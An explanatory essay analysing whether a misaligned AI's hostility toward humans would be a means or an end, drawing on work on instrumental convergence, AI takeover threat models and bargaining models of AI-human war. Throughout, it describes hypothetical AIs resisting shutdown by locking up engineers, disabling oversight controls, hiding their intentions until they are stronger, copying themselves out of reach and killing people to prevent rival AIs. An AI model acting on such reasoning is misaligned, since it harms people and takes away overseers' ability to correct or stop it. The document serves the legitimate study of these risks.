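# Instrumental and terminal hostility of an AI toward humans

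## What it means for an AI to be hostile to humans

An artificial intelligence (AI) that disables the people who could switch it off may be trying to keep working, or it may hate them, and its actions could look the same in either case. Suppose an AI running a data centre learns that the engineers plan to shut it down, so it locks them in the control room and cuts off their phones. If it wants to get on with its work, the engineers matter to it only because they can shut it down, and it would have left them alone had they dropped the plan. If it wants them to suffer, the planned shutdown is at most an occasion for harming them, and dropping the plan wouldn't have saved them.

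An AI is hostile to humans if it is disposed to choose actions because they harm, weaken or remove humans. Philosophers distinguish terminal values, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental values, which it wants only because they help it get something else. Most people, for example, value freedom from pain terminally and money instrumentally. An AI's hostility is terminal if harming humans is itself one of its goals, and instrumental if the AI is hostile only because harming humans serves another goal, such as avoiding shutdown.

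The distinction matters most in work on misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals or conduct go seriously against what its developers intended. Much of this work is about AI takeover, in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans. A threat model is a specific account of how an AI would come to cause a catastrophe, and anyone who writes one has to assume some motive for the AI, whether or not they state it.

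### Indifference and the two kinds of hostility

An AI can also kill people without being hostile to them. An indifferent AI places neither positive nor negative value on humans and harms them as a side effect, for instance by building factories on the farmland that feeds them.

An AI's total value can be written as G + bD, where G is how well it does on its other goals, D is the amount of human loss, and b is the weight it gives that loss for its own sake. The AI is indifferent to people if b is zero, terminally hostile if b is positive, so that human loss adds to the total, and caring if b is negative.

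No value of b is unique to instrumental hostility. Usually b is zero, as with indifference, and the AI is hostile because its circumstances make hurting people raise G. Even an AI with a slightly negative b, one that would rather not hurt anybody, will attack if the gain in G outweighs its reluctance. Instrumental hostility differs from indifference in why the harmful act helps the AI. Factories on farmland would be just as useful to the AI if nobody had ever lived there, whereas locking up the engineers is useful only because it stops them from doing something.

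Writers on AI risk often fail to distinguish these two. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares sets out to explain why an AI "truly indifferent to humanity" would destroy it. One reason is that the AI could use the energy in living things, in which case the killing is a side effect. But Soares also argues that humans who have just built one superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) could build a second, and that killing everyone is probably easier than guarding against the rival. An AI that acts on this reasoning targets people because of what they might do, so its choices are hostile even though its ultimate goals are indifferent to humans. Describing an AI as "indifferent" in a threat model therefore doesn't establish whether it would target anyone.

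Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied under the same post that an AI with no concern at all for humans could kill them for resources, but that this was less likely than several other ways AI might kill people. For example, weak AIs might carry out threats to make humans back down, AIs might seize resources from humans to win a war against other AIs, or AIs might simply not like humans much. This is one researcher's judgement and is not based on a calculation, but it is a reason to plan for cases other than pure indifference.

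### Instrumental convergence

The main argument for expecting instrumental hostility starts from the claim that many different goals give an agent reason to seek the same few things. Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In this argument, a system that pursues goals has reason to model its own workings and improve them. As it improves itself, it will tend to make its goals precise, in the form of a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes), and to behave more like the rational agent of economics. Such an agent protects its utility function from alteration, because a changed version of itself would pursue something else. It also protects itself from damage, acquires resources and tries to use them efficiently.

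In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined this into what is now known as the instrumental convergence thesis. The standard illustration is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no terminal interest in survival, but it predicts that there will be fewer paperclips if it is destroyed, so it has a reason to stay in operation. It has the same kind of reason to keep its present goal and to gather materials. The same reasoning applies to almost any other open-ended goal. Yudkowsky drew the consequence for humans in a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan answered on a blog (Caplan 2016). He argued that the paperclip-maker can hurt people without hating them, because leaving them alive means giving up paperclips it could otherwise make.

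LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two exceptions to convergence: a weaker AI that shares all its goals with a stronger one and might destroy itself to avoid getting in the way, and an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Such designs are rare. More importantly, convergence alone implies only that an AI would want to stay switched on and have more resources. Concluding that it would be hostile also requires assuming that humans stand in its way and that attacking them looks better to it than persuading them, avoiding them or giving in.

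Heylighen (2026) raises a broader objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Living things die unless they constantly maintain themselves, and natural selection has given them an urge to do so. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have no such history. They produce outputs for others, and on Heylighen's account they take their goals from users' prompts, so they have no drive of their own to survive or dominate. Heylighen also argues that no real intelligence could maximise a utility function, because when many variables interact, there are more possible outcomes than any physical computer could evaluate.

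The point about drives seems to matter less than it first appears, because the convergence argument doesn't assume an inborn urge to survive. The paperclip-maker has a reason to stay on because that lets it make paperclips, and an AI could get a goal of that sort from a prompt as easily as from anywhere else. The computational objection weakens Omohundro's picture of a system that grows ever closer to a perfect economic agent. It does much less to weaken the modest version of the argument, since a system can work out, without evaluating every possible future, that it will finish nothing once it is off.

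### "Neither hates you, nor loves you"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, wrote that the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. The sentence appeared in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, and most discussions of AI motives eventually mention it.

The sentence predates the book. It already appears in Yudkowsky's *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*, the Korean translation of a draft of the chapter by Yudkowsky (2006) dated 31 August 2006. A version of the chapter was circulating by 6 June 2006, when Yudkowsky answered a critic of it on a mailing list, but it is unclear whether that version included the sentence. The underlying contrast appears earlier still in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, whose abstract lists "uncaring" and "hostile"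 as separate ways for an AI to turn out badly.

Yudkowsky was arguing that an AI could kill people without hating them. His claim is about an AI that has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, and can rearrange all the matter in the solar system. Just before making the claim, he writes that this is fatal if the AI chooses without specific regard to what the rearrangement does to living things and people. So b = 0 is enough for extinction if the AI has enough power.

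Yudkowsky's AI doesn't need to fight humans with robot armies or blackmail, because they lose before they realize they should act. But an AI that engineers can still switch off may have good reason to act against them. The sentence is therefore a poor guide to weaker systems, where instrumental hostility matters most.

Yudkowsky's line that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you" can describe what to expect when nobody has given the AI any concern for humans, but it can't rule out an AI that wants to harm them. In the same chapter, he warns against generalising over all possible minds, because two AI designs might be less alike than a human and a petunia. In a reply to Soares, Christiano argued that sparing humanity would take so little of a powerful AI's resources that even a tiny preference about humans, for or against, would determine what happens to them. If he is right, it matters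 a great deal whether the AI's preference about humans is exactly zero or merely close to it. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment altogether.

### Hostility without feeling

The definition of hostility concerns what drives an AI's choices and does not mention anger or any other experience. Heylighen, who denies that language models feel anything, defines values as systematic preferences, the criteria by which an agent consistently picks some options over others. Terminal hostility in this sense is a systematic preference for human loss. An AI could have this preference without any internal state resembling hatred. If an AI did feel hatred but the feeling never affected its choices, it would not count as hostile.

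Yudkowsky's 2006 draft illustrates with a car ride how one can attribute an aim without knowing about the inner life behind it. A visitor being driven to the airport by a friend in a strange city can't predict the turns but can predict the destination. If the friend had started from a different house, the turns would have been different, but the car would still have arrived at the airport. Similarly, an observer has grounds for calling an AI terminally hostile if its choices keep leading to human loss from many starting points, including those where the loss gains it nothing else.

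The observer is also likely to see hatred where there is none. The draft describes a 1996 study in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil gave people stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. Participants still thought about Uncomp in strongly human terms, though less so than others who read the same stories about God. Yudkowsky's example from film is Agent Smith in *The Matrix*, who is supposedly a machine but whose face shows ordinary human disgust.

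### Why the kind of hostility matters

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question. They argue that badly specified objectives, human misuse and reckless institutions can all cause catastrophe without malevolence, so it is more useful to ask what a system is pursuing, what it can do and whether anyone can intervene. This is sound advice about where danger comes from. But asking what a system is pursuing includes asking whether it is pursuing harm, and the answer affects what people can do once they face a hostile AI.

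The data centre example can be worked through with invented figures. Let D be 1 if the AI disables the engineers and 0 if it leaves them alone. If the shutdown is planned, the AI can reach G = 20 by leaving them alone and G = 90 by disabling them. If the shutdown is called off, it can reach G = 100 by leaving them alone, since it keeps running and keeps their help, and still G = 90 by disabling them. The table shows total value, G + bD.

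| | Leaves engineers alone | Disables them, b = 0 | Disables them, b = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown planned | 20 | 90 | 120 |
| Shutdown called off | 100 | 90 | 120 |

Calling off the shutdown protects the engineers from the AI with b = 0, which now does better by leaving them alone, but not from the AI with b = 30. Surrendering, by handing over the switch for good, also removes the first AI's reason to attack. The second AI still gains by attacking, but its gain falls from 100 to 20.

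People can still bargain with a terminally hostile AI. If the shutdown is off and the engineers can offer the AI with b = 30 something worth more than 20 to it in return for their safety, it should accept. A credible threat can also work. If a second team is certain to shut that AI down after any attack, attacking yields a G of only 10 and a total of 40, well short of the 100 it gets by behaving. An AI with b = 5 would leave the engineers alone as soon as the shutdown was off, without any offer or threat, just as an AI with no hatred would.

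Bargains with an AI that has b = 0 can also fail. Surrender works only if the AI believes it, and Soares worries that humans who surrender could still build a rival superintelligence later. One commenter answered that a superintelligence could police every human using very few of its resources, in which case it would have little need to kill them. Trade lasts only as long as humans have something to offer, and Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

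The motive also affects when the harm ends. An indifferent AI harms people for as long as its projects happen to harm them, and those who can get out of the way may survive. Instrumental hostility ends when humans can no longer obstruct the AI, either because they are dead or disarmed and under watch. Terminal hostility continues as long as there are people left to harm, and a sadistic AI, one whose aim was human suffering, would have a reason to keep them alive.

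## How to tell hostility as a means from hostility as an end

Someone judging an AI's motive usually has only its choices to go on, and a single attack fits either kind of hostility. The two kinds come apart when circumstances change, and the expression G + bD shows how. An AI deciding whether to harm people compares that option with the best alternative open to it. Let ΔG be the difference that choosing harm makes to its other goals, and ΔD the difference it makes to human loss. The AI harms people when

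ΔG + bΔD > 0.

If harming humans greatly advances an AI's other goals (ΔG is large), an observer learns little from an attack about b, the weight the AI gives to harming humans as an end. The observer can learn more by changing ΔG while holding the amount of harm, ΔD, fixed, because b equals −ΔG/ΔD at the point where the AI switches between harming and not harming.

### Four tests

The simplest test is to remove the threat or obstacle and see whether the harm stops, as it does in the data centre example when b = 0. The AI has to believe the change is real, though. If it suspects a trick, as far as it can tell the threat is still there.

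An observer can also leave the threat in place and give the AI a harmless way to avoid it that serves its other goals just as well. For example, if the AI could move its work to a second data centre before the shutdown, locking up the engineers would gain it nothing extra, so ΔG would be zero and only the sign of b would matter.

One test measures how much of something it wants an AI will give up to harm humans when it gets nothing else in return. An AI with b = 0 will give up nothing.

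Finally, the observer can watch what the AI does once people can no longer obstruct it, when instrumental hostility should end. In a real takeover this test would come too late to be useful, so it is better suited to simulations and games. Its result is also easy to misread. If Soares is right that surviving humans might build a rival superintelligence, even an AI with b = 0 has a reason to keep killing after it appears to have won.

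*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) formalizes this kind of reasoning. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that other action guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

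This separates hostility from indifference, but not the two kinds of hostility from each other, because an agent intends its means as well as its ends. In the same paper's example, a coffee-fetching robot intends to resist being switched off, since it would skip that step if it were sure to stay on. To find out whether harm is an end, the observer has to guarantee every other goal the harm might serve and see whether the agent still does harm. If the robot still fights the person at the switch when the coffee is certain to arrive, getting coffee was not its only reason for fighting.

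### A worked example

Suppose that harming people always adds 10 to D. While humans threaten to shut the AI down, harming them also adds 5 to G. Once the threat is gone, harming them subtracts 2 from G, because an attack then only uses up resources. The table shows ΔG + bΔD for three AIs. In the last row, the threat remains, but the AI has an equally good harmless option.

| | ΔG | b = 0 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
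|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under threat of shutdown | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Threat gone | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Under threat, with a harmless route | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The AI with b = 0 harms people only under threat, while the AI with b = 0.3 harms them either way. The AI with b = 0.1 hates people a little, but it also stops when the threat is gone, because it would gain 1 from the harm and lose 2 by attacking. Removing the threat therefore reveals hatred only if b is above 0.2. The original attack shows only that b is above −0.5. An AI that attacks under threat and stops when the threat is gone could care mildly about people, be indifferent to them or hate them mildly.

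Offering a harmless route detects even weak hatred, since any positive b decides the choice when ΔG is zero. But an AI with b = 0 has no reason to prefer either route, so it might take the harmful one by chance or habit. The observer can break this tie by making the harmless route slightly better. With a margin of 0.5, only an AI with b above 0.05 still chooses harm. The observer can then measure b by raising the margin step by step until the AI stops choosing harm. The AI with b = 0.1 will give up as much as 1 to do the harm, and the AI with b = 0.3 will give up as much as 3.

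Overlooking a b of 0.1 could be a serious mistake if the AI later became more powerful. If the cost of an attack fell from 2 to 0.5, the AI would attack people who posed no threat to it, even though its values hadn't changed.

### Running the tests

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) builds similar contrasts into seven tasks for AI agents that work through a computer terminal. In one task, the agent must preserve a machine-learning training run that a cost control is about to terminate. The official path is to save the run's progress and request an extension, and the shortcut is to disable the control. Ten models took shortcuts of this kind in 86 of 1,680 test runs, or 5.1%. Blocking the official path raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the matched baseline, a far clearer effect than telling the agent that success was critical. Another pair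 of conditions permits the shortcut and varies only whether it is useful.

These shortcuts broke rules but weren't aimed at hurting anyone, so their rates can't be used to estimate b. The same design can still be used to study hostility. Instrumental hostility predicts that an agent will harm people mainly when it has no other way to reach its goal, so it wouldn't explain an agent that harms them when it gains nothing by doing so.

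Hostility that outlasts a threat may come from a model's failure to work out what a change in its situation implies, rather than from hatred. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had models from the Qwen 2.5 family play a repeated game in which each player decides how much to put into a shared pot. People put in less as the rounds go by, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, yet they played no differently in a round that the prompt marked as the last. A model like this could go on attacking after a threat had passed because it hadn't adjusted. If it also keeps up harmless precautions that have become pointless, failure to adjust is the better explanation.

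Changing the situation can also change more than the observer intended. Ward and colleagues report that GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made the danger more obvious, but the definition, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4 and stopped because the user already knew how. An observer who tells a model that "the shutdown is cancelled" runs the same risk, and should try several wordings before drawing a conclusion.

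Psychologists have tested whether people will put in extra effort to hurt someone. *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes work by Buckels and colleagues in which participants could blast an innocent opponent with white noise. Among those who scored high on one of the "dark" personality traits, only the sadists turned up the blasts when they realised that the opponent wouldn't fight back. They were also the only ones who would spend extra time and energy to be able to deliver the noise.

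*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) uses a design that would be easy to adapt for AI. Each participant receives 40 tokens, worth a penny each, and may spend up to 20 of them to reduce another person's 100. Each token spent destroys five of the other person's, and the spender gains nothing. Spending therefore makes sense only if the participant values the loss of each of the other person's tokens at more than a fifth of one of their own. But participants first read about how the other person did on a task, and some might pay because they think that person deserves to lose. The amount someone spends shows how much they want the harm, but finding out why they want it takes further tests.

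### Spite, sadism and retributivism

Terminal hostility takes different forms depending on what the agent counts as loss. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines a spiteful agent as one intrinsically motivated to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions. *Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, at least in some contexts, whether or not the sadist takes pleasure in it. Retributivism is a terminal preference for harming those the agent judges to have done wrong. Macé et al. treat it as a form of spite, and Buhler counts the wish to see wrongdoers suffer as a form of sadism, so the three overlap.

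A spiteful AI and a sadistic AI would still act differently in some cases. Suppose a novelist dies hoping that her last manuscript will be published, and an AI secretly destroys the only copy. Nobody suffers, since nobody else knew of it, but the AI has frustrated her preference. A spiteful AI would want this outcome, while a sadistic one would have no reason to. If a man badly wants to go through a painful initiation, a sadistic AI would gladly put him through it, whereas an AI that only wanted to frustrate people would refuse.

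A retributivist AI would have no interest in the novelist or the initiate, because neither has done anything wrong. It would want to imprison a remorseful thief who wants to lose his freedom for a few years and would be comfortable in prison. A purely spiteful AI would have no reason to imprison him, because he would get what he wants, and a sadistic AI would have no reason to either, because he wouldn't suffer.

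Human behaviour often mixes hostility as a means with hostility as an end. Buhler describes someone who eats more meat in front of a vegetarian to enjoy the vegetarian's distress. This is sadism that works through spite, because the meat-eater wants the distress and causes it by offending against the vegetarian's principles. Other acts only look sadistic. People who enjoy bullfights may lack empathy for the bull and like an impressive spectacle, in which case they would enjoy it just as much if the bull felt nothing.

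Anyone testing an AI therefore has to decide what D measures. If the test lets the AI give up something to bring about someone's painless death, a sadistic AI may decline, and its refusal would look like indifference. A retributivist AI would pass every test in which the possible victims were innocent.

### Revenge that also deters

Punishing someone who has attacked you may discourage the next attack, so revenge can be instrumental, terminal or both. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* is a plan for research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to reduce risks of astronomical suffering. Taylor says tests of AI must distinguish a tendency to punish disproportionately from deterrence and the enforcement of norms. Macé and colleagues want AIs to sometimes punish uncooperative behaviour, and they think good tests for spite have yet to be developed.

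Research on people suggests which conditions to vary when testing an AI. Buhler quotes a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, which found that people in economic games take revenge even when they know they won't meet the other player again. When deciding how severely to punish, people attend more to whether the punishment matches the offence than to whether it will prevent future harm. When asked to justify their revenge, they cite deterrence, but the review presents evidence that they often make up this reason afterwards. An AI's own explanation of why it retaliated deserves the same suspicion.

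An observer can test why an AI punishes by making the punishment useless as a deterrent. The test requires that the offender will never deal with the AI again, that nobody else will hear of the punishment, and that the AI knows both facts. An AI that punishes only to deter should then stop. The punishment has to be secret because an AI with b = 0 may otherwise punish a stranger it will never meet again to keep a reputation for retaliating.

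### When neither motive is enough alone

Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. She would not donate for any one of these reasons alone. An AI may also attack humans for several reasons combined, and testing whether it still attacks once the threat is removed then gives a misleading answer about why it does so.

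If the risk of detection by humans lowers the value of any attack by 6, the AI with b = 0.3 from the worked example still attacks under threat, because its total is 5 − 6 + 3 = 2. When the threat is gone, the total falls to −2 − 6 + 3 = −5 and the AI stops, so an observer would probably conclude that its hostility was instrumental. But an AI with b = 0 would not have attacked even under threat, since its total would be 5 − 6 = −1. The attack therefore depended on both the threat and the hatred. To discover this, the observer would have to remove the threat and then reduce what the AI loses by causing harm, or offer it a harmless alternative while the threat was still in place.

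### When training turns a means into an end

An AI might begin by harming people to achieve some other goal and end up valuing the harm itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a related confusion in reward learning, where a system infers from people's choices what it should be rewarded for. People often choose things for what they lead to. Someone who dislikes vegetables may eat them to stay healthy, and standard methods can wrongly conclude that the person values vegetables for their own sake.

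The paper's mathematical example has three states. An agent waits for a long time in a common state, passes through a means with a reward of -1, reaches a goal with a large reward M, and returns to waiting. Suppose the learned reward function instead gives the means a reward of M/20. If M is 20 and the wait is about 100 steps, the learned function gives the agent 1 per step for staying at the means forever and about 0.2 per step for going round the loop, so the agent stays. Its true reward is then -1 at every step, the worst possible result. The paper proves that even slight confusion of means with ends has the same effect when M is large enough and the goal is hard enough to revisit.

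An AI rewarded during training for disabling people who get in the way of its task could go on disabling them even when it no longer had a task to protect. It would then be terminally hostile, at least toward people in that role, however the preference arose.

An AI could harm people out of habit, without wanting the harm. Suppose an AI has learned to trap people in a control room by cutting the power. An observer can rewire the switch so that it only dims the lights, and give the AI another way to trap them. An AI acting from habit keeps using the switch, while one that wants the harm changes to the new method.

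### Hatred of some people only

An AI could also hate one group and be indifferent to everyone else, which Macé and colleagues call group-specific spite. Each group then has its own weight, and the AI's total value is G + b₁D₁ + b₂D₂. With the figures from the worked example and no threat, an AI with b₁ = 0.3 and b₂ = 0 attacks members of the hated group, for a total of 1, and leaves others alone, because attacking them would yield −2. Tests on the general public would therefore not detect its hostility.

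Taylor counts a system as preferring a consequence only if it chooses actions that it believes make that consequence more likely, and does so across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training. For selective hatred, those contexts have to include members of the hated group. The observer also has to rule out an instrumental reason for targeting that group. An AI that attacks only safety researchers may do so because only they can shut it down. If it also pursues retired researchers who no longer have access to any controls, hatred of the group becomes the more plausible explanation.

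### Hostile and instrumental aggression in psychology

Psychologists have long made a similar distinction about people. The longitudinal study *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* credits one version to Hartup, who separated hostile aggression, which is force used for its own sake, from instrumental aggression, which is force used to obtain a goal. Young children are more likely to tug at one another's toys than to hit or kick for no apparent reason.

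The distinction between hostile and instrumental aggression gradually came to involve more than motive. Anderson and Bushman (2002), in *Human Aggression*, summarise the traditional view that hostile aggression is impulsive, angry and provoked, and ultimately aims to hurt the target, whereas instrumental aggression is premeditated and unprovoked, and aims at something else.

Bushman and Anderson (2001), in *Is It Time to Pull the Plug on the Hostile Versus Instrumental Aggression Dichotomy?*, argued that dividing human aggression into hostile and instrumental kinds was no longer useful. They objected that the division confuses a person's motive with whether they act automatically or deliberately. A person can plan for months to hurt an enemy, or snatch a purse on impulse. The paper's second objection is that the division ignores acts with several motives, such as an angry attack that is also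 meant to discourage further provocation.

Their own account still considers motive, but at two levels. All aggression has harm as its immediate goal, but acts differ in their ultimate goals. Robbers and assailants both intend to harm the victim, but robbery is mainly for profit, while assault is mainly for the harm itself. The coffee robot likewise intends its means as well as its end.

Later researchers have treated motive and self-control separately. *To troll or not to troll* describes a model by Runions and colleagues that sorts online aggression by whether it reacts to provocation or seeks a reward, and by whether it is impulsive or controlled. The four combinations are rage, revenge, reward and recreation. Better measurement has also supported part of the older distinction. According to *Do Distinct Groups of Reactively and Proactively Aggressive Children Exist?*, older questionnaires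 asked about the same act under different motives, such as hitting when angry and hitting for fun, and the scores for reactive and proactive aggression were correlated. Newer questionnaires separate the motive from the frequency of the aggression, and the correlation is low and statistically insignificant.

Despite these objections, the distinction between means and ends still holds for AI, but an attack need not be only one or the other. Under G + bD, a single attack can serve both motives, and the useful questions are how large b is and whether the AI would have attacked if b were zero. The manner of an attack is poor evidence on either point, because an AI could plan cruelty calmly or produce a sudden stream of abuse with no aim at all.

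The number of attacks also doesn't settle whether hostility is a means or an end. Suppose one model harms people in 90% of trials where they threaten it and never otherwise, while another harms them in 10% of trials whether they threaten it or not. The first model attacks more often and may well be more dangerous to the people running it, but the second model's behaviour gives some reason to suspect a positive b.

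## When attacking humans serves an AI's other goals

An AI that gives human loss no weight (b = 0) gets nothing from a fight except what winning brings it. It should attack only if it expects to do better by fighting than by living with humans. Let V be the value of complete victory to the AI's other goals, p its chance of winning, and c the cost of fighting, which it pays whether it wins or loses. If a failed attack leaves the AI with nothing, it attacks when

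pV − c > value of peace.

The left side minus the right side is ΔG, the effect of choosing harm on the AI's other goals. Spite would add to the left side, so humans would have to offer the AI more for it to choose peace.

### What peace has to be worth

Suppose victory is worth 100 to an AI, it has a 60% chance of winning, and fighting reduces its payoff by 10 whether or not it wins. An attack is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. If the AI can count on a peace worth 55, it won't attack. But if it sees a 20% risk that humans will later shut it down, leaving it with nothing, the same peace is worth only 0.8 × 55 = 44, and it attacks. With these numbers, it attacks whenever it puts the shutdown risk above one in eleven, or about 9%.

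This war would leave humans worse off too. If they also lose 10 by fighting, they can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30, so the two sides together expect 80 from a fight over something worth 100. Both would prefer any secure split that gives the AI between 50 and 70. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, gives an example in which war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the total from war, which leaves 20% for them to divide by agreement.

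Rational parties sometimes fight even though, in theory, a deal that is better for both always exists. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarises the two main reasons that the political scientist James Fearon gave for this in 1995. Each side has reason to misrepresent what it knows about its own strength and resolve, and the sides may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. If humans think the AI's chance of winning is 30% when it is really 60%, they will estimate that attacking is worth 20 to the AI and may think an offer of 30 is generous, but the AI will reject it.

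Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that private information often explains long wars poorly, and puts more weight on commitment problems, including in preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks. Goldstein (2025) applies this theory to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* and concludes that information and commitment problems are both especially likely between AIs and humans. People have trouble measuring an AI's capabilities and reading its inner workings, and AIs and humans analyse information differently.

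The 20% risk of shutdown in the example comes from a commitment problem. Developers may sincerely promise to leave an AI running, but they can't bind future management, a government, or even themselves once a better model comes along. Shifts in power make this worse. If humans expect the AI to be stronger next year, they have a reason to strike now. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's alarm at the rise of Athens. The AI has a reason to keep quiet until its chances improve, so a period of good behaviour is weak evidence that it prefers peace.

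Peace is harder to keep with a much stronger AI. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning a prize worth 100 and would lose 1 by fighting, an attack is worth 98 to it. Only an offer of 98 or more would keep the peace, leaving humans with 2 at most. That probably isn't enough to live on if the prize is the Earth. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, eight billion people would take up about 4% of the world's land, not counting farmland. But 2% would be far more than enough if the prize is the matter and energy of many galaxies.

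### Humans as a shutdown risk

Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky compares an AI pursuing a goal to the chess computer Deep Blue, which chose moves that fitted a plan for checkmate but didn't desire checkmate as a person would. An AI assistant told to buy a great television at a great price might similarly treat deceiving a seller as another step in its plan.

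Humans have ordinary commercial reasons to threaten AIs with shutdown. Salib and Goldstein note that an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The owner has a strong incentive to delete the first AI and may legally do so. The owner also keeps the whole benefit of the replacement, while everyone who might side with the owner shares the danger of the AI retaliating. The owner is therefore likely to shut AIs down more readily than the public would want.

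At first the AI needs to target only the people who can turn it off. But an AI that killed a chief executive for trying to shut it down would then face a much larger coalition, including governments. Salib and Goldstein therefore treat an attack as an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. They model the choice with the payoffs below, listing the AI's first.

| | Humans attack the AI | Humans ignore the AI |
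|---|---|---|
| AI attacks humans | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The same is true for humans, so both attack and get 1,000 each, though they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. The payoffs are assumptions, and Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit. They intend the model for AIs of roughly human ability, within wide margins, because humans can switch off a much weaker AI and a much stronger one has little to fear from a human attack.

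An AI that would attack humans to avoid being shut down loses that motive when shutdown no longer threatens its goals. It could reach that point without violence by copying itself to computers that its owners don't control, though people would then have a reason to hunt down the copies. An AI with a limited goal may also lack the motive. If it only wants to finish a report by Friday, being switched off on Saturday doesn't affect that goal.

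### Humans as rivals for resources

People own and use things that an AI could use for its own goals, such as computers, power stations, land and metal. The AI is hostile rather than indifferent if it acts against people because they defend these things or would otherwise use them up. It gains whatever it takes, minus what it uses or loses in taking it. It needs to target only people who own, guard or consume the resource. Its motive ends when it has what it wants, finds a source that is easier to get, or would lose less by buying the resource than by fighting for it.

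How much this motive matters depends on what else the AI can reach. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI could take the energy in living things as well as the sun's, provided that harvesting living things yields more energy than it uses. Christiano replied with a guess that killing humans would give an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth livable would slow its expansion by about a month. He therefore thinks that even a tiny preference about humans would decide their fate, but his estimates apply only to an AI that can reach other stars. An AI confined to Earth, or in a great hurry, would gain much more from taking the same resources.

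Even a selfish AI that can take everything may prefer to take less. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that humans own. If humans can punish theft and would find it worthwhile, the AI trades with them. If they can't, but can move to a rival AI's territory, it takes little enough that they stay. If they have nowhere to go, it can still tax them instead of taking everything, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce more.

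Whether an AI taxes humans or takes everything they have depends on how patient it is. If taking everything yields 100 now and 10 in every later period, while a tax yields 30 in every period, then taxing means giving up 70 now to gain 20 in each later period. Under Thompson's condition, the AI taxes when δ × (100 − 10) is at least 100 − 30, where δ is the value it places now on a unit received one period later. So δ must be at least about 0.78. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. Even an AI with one chance to take anything might pay in advance, because it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined yet. The worst outcome in his models occurs only if the AI is short-sighted, can't be punished and can't be escaped.

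This argument's weakness is that Thompson's AI can trade with humans, steal or skim from them, tax them or ignore them, but can't replace them. He assumes that using human labour will continue to take fewer of the AI's resources than doing the work itself. If Soares is right that a capable enough AI could rearrange people's atoms into something more useful, people aren't worth preserving for what they provide. Patience could then make things worse for humans, because a patient AI would be more willing to accept losses now from replacing people in return for higher output later.

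### Humans as builders of another superintelligence

A victorious AI might still worry that the surviving humans would build the rival superintelligence that Soares warns about. To protect itself without killing them, it would need either infrastructure that could withstand any such rival or monitoring that worked even on people trying to evade it. He thinks taking humans apart would be easier than either.

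By attacking humans to stop them from building a rival AI, the AI would protect everything else it has won. The immediate targets would be the people and factories capable of producing advanced AI, but the argument extends to everyone, since survivors could relearn the skills and rebuild the factories. Surrender wouldn't end this motive, which would last until people had no means of building a rival or the AI was so far ahead that no rival they built could catch up.

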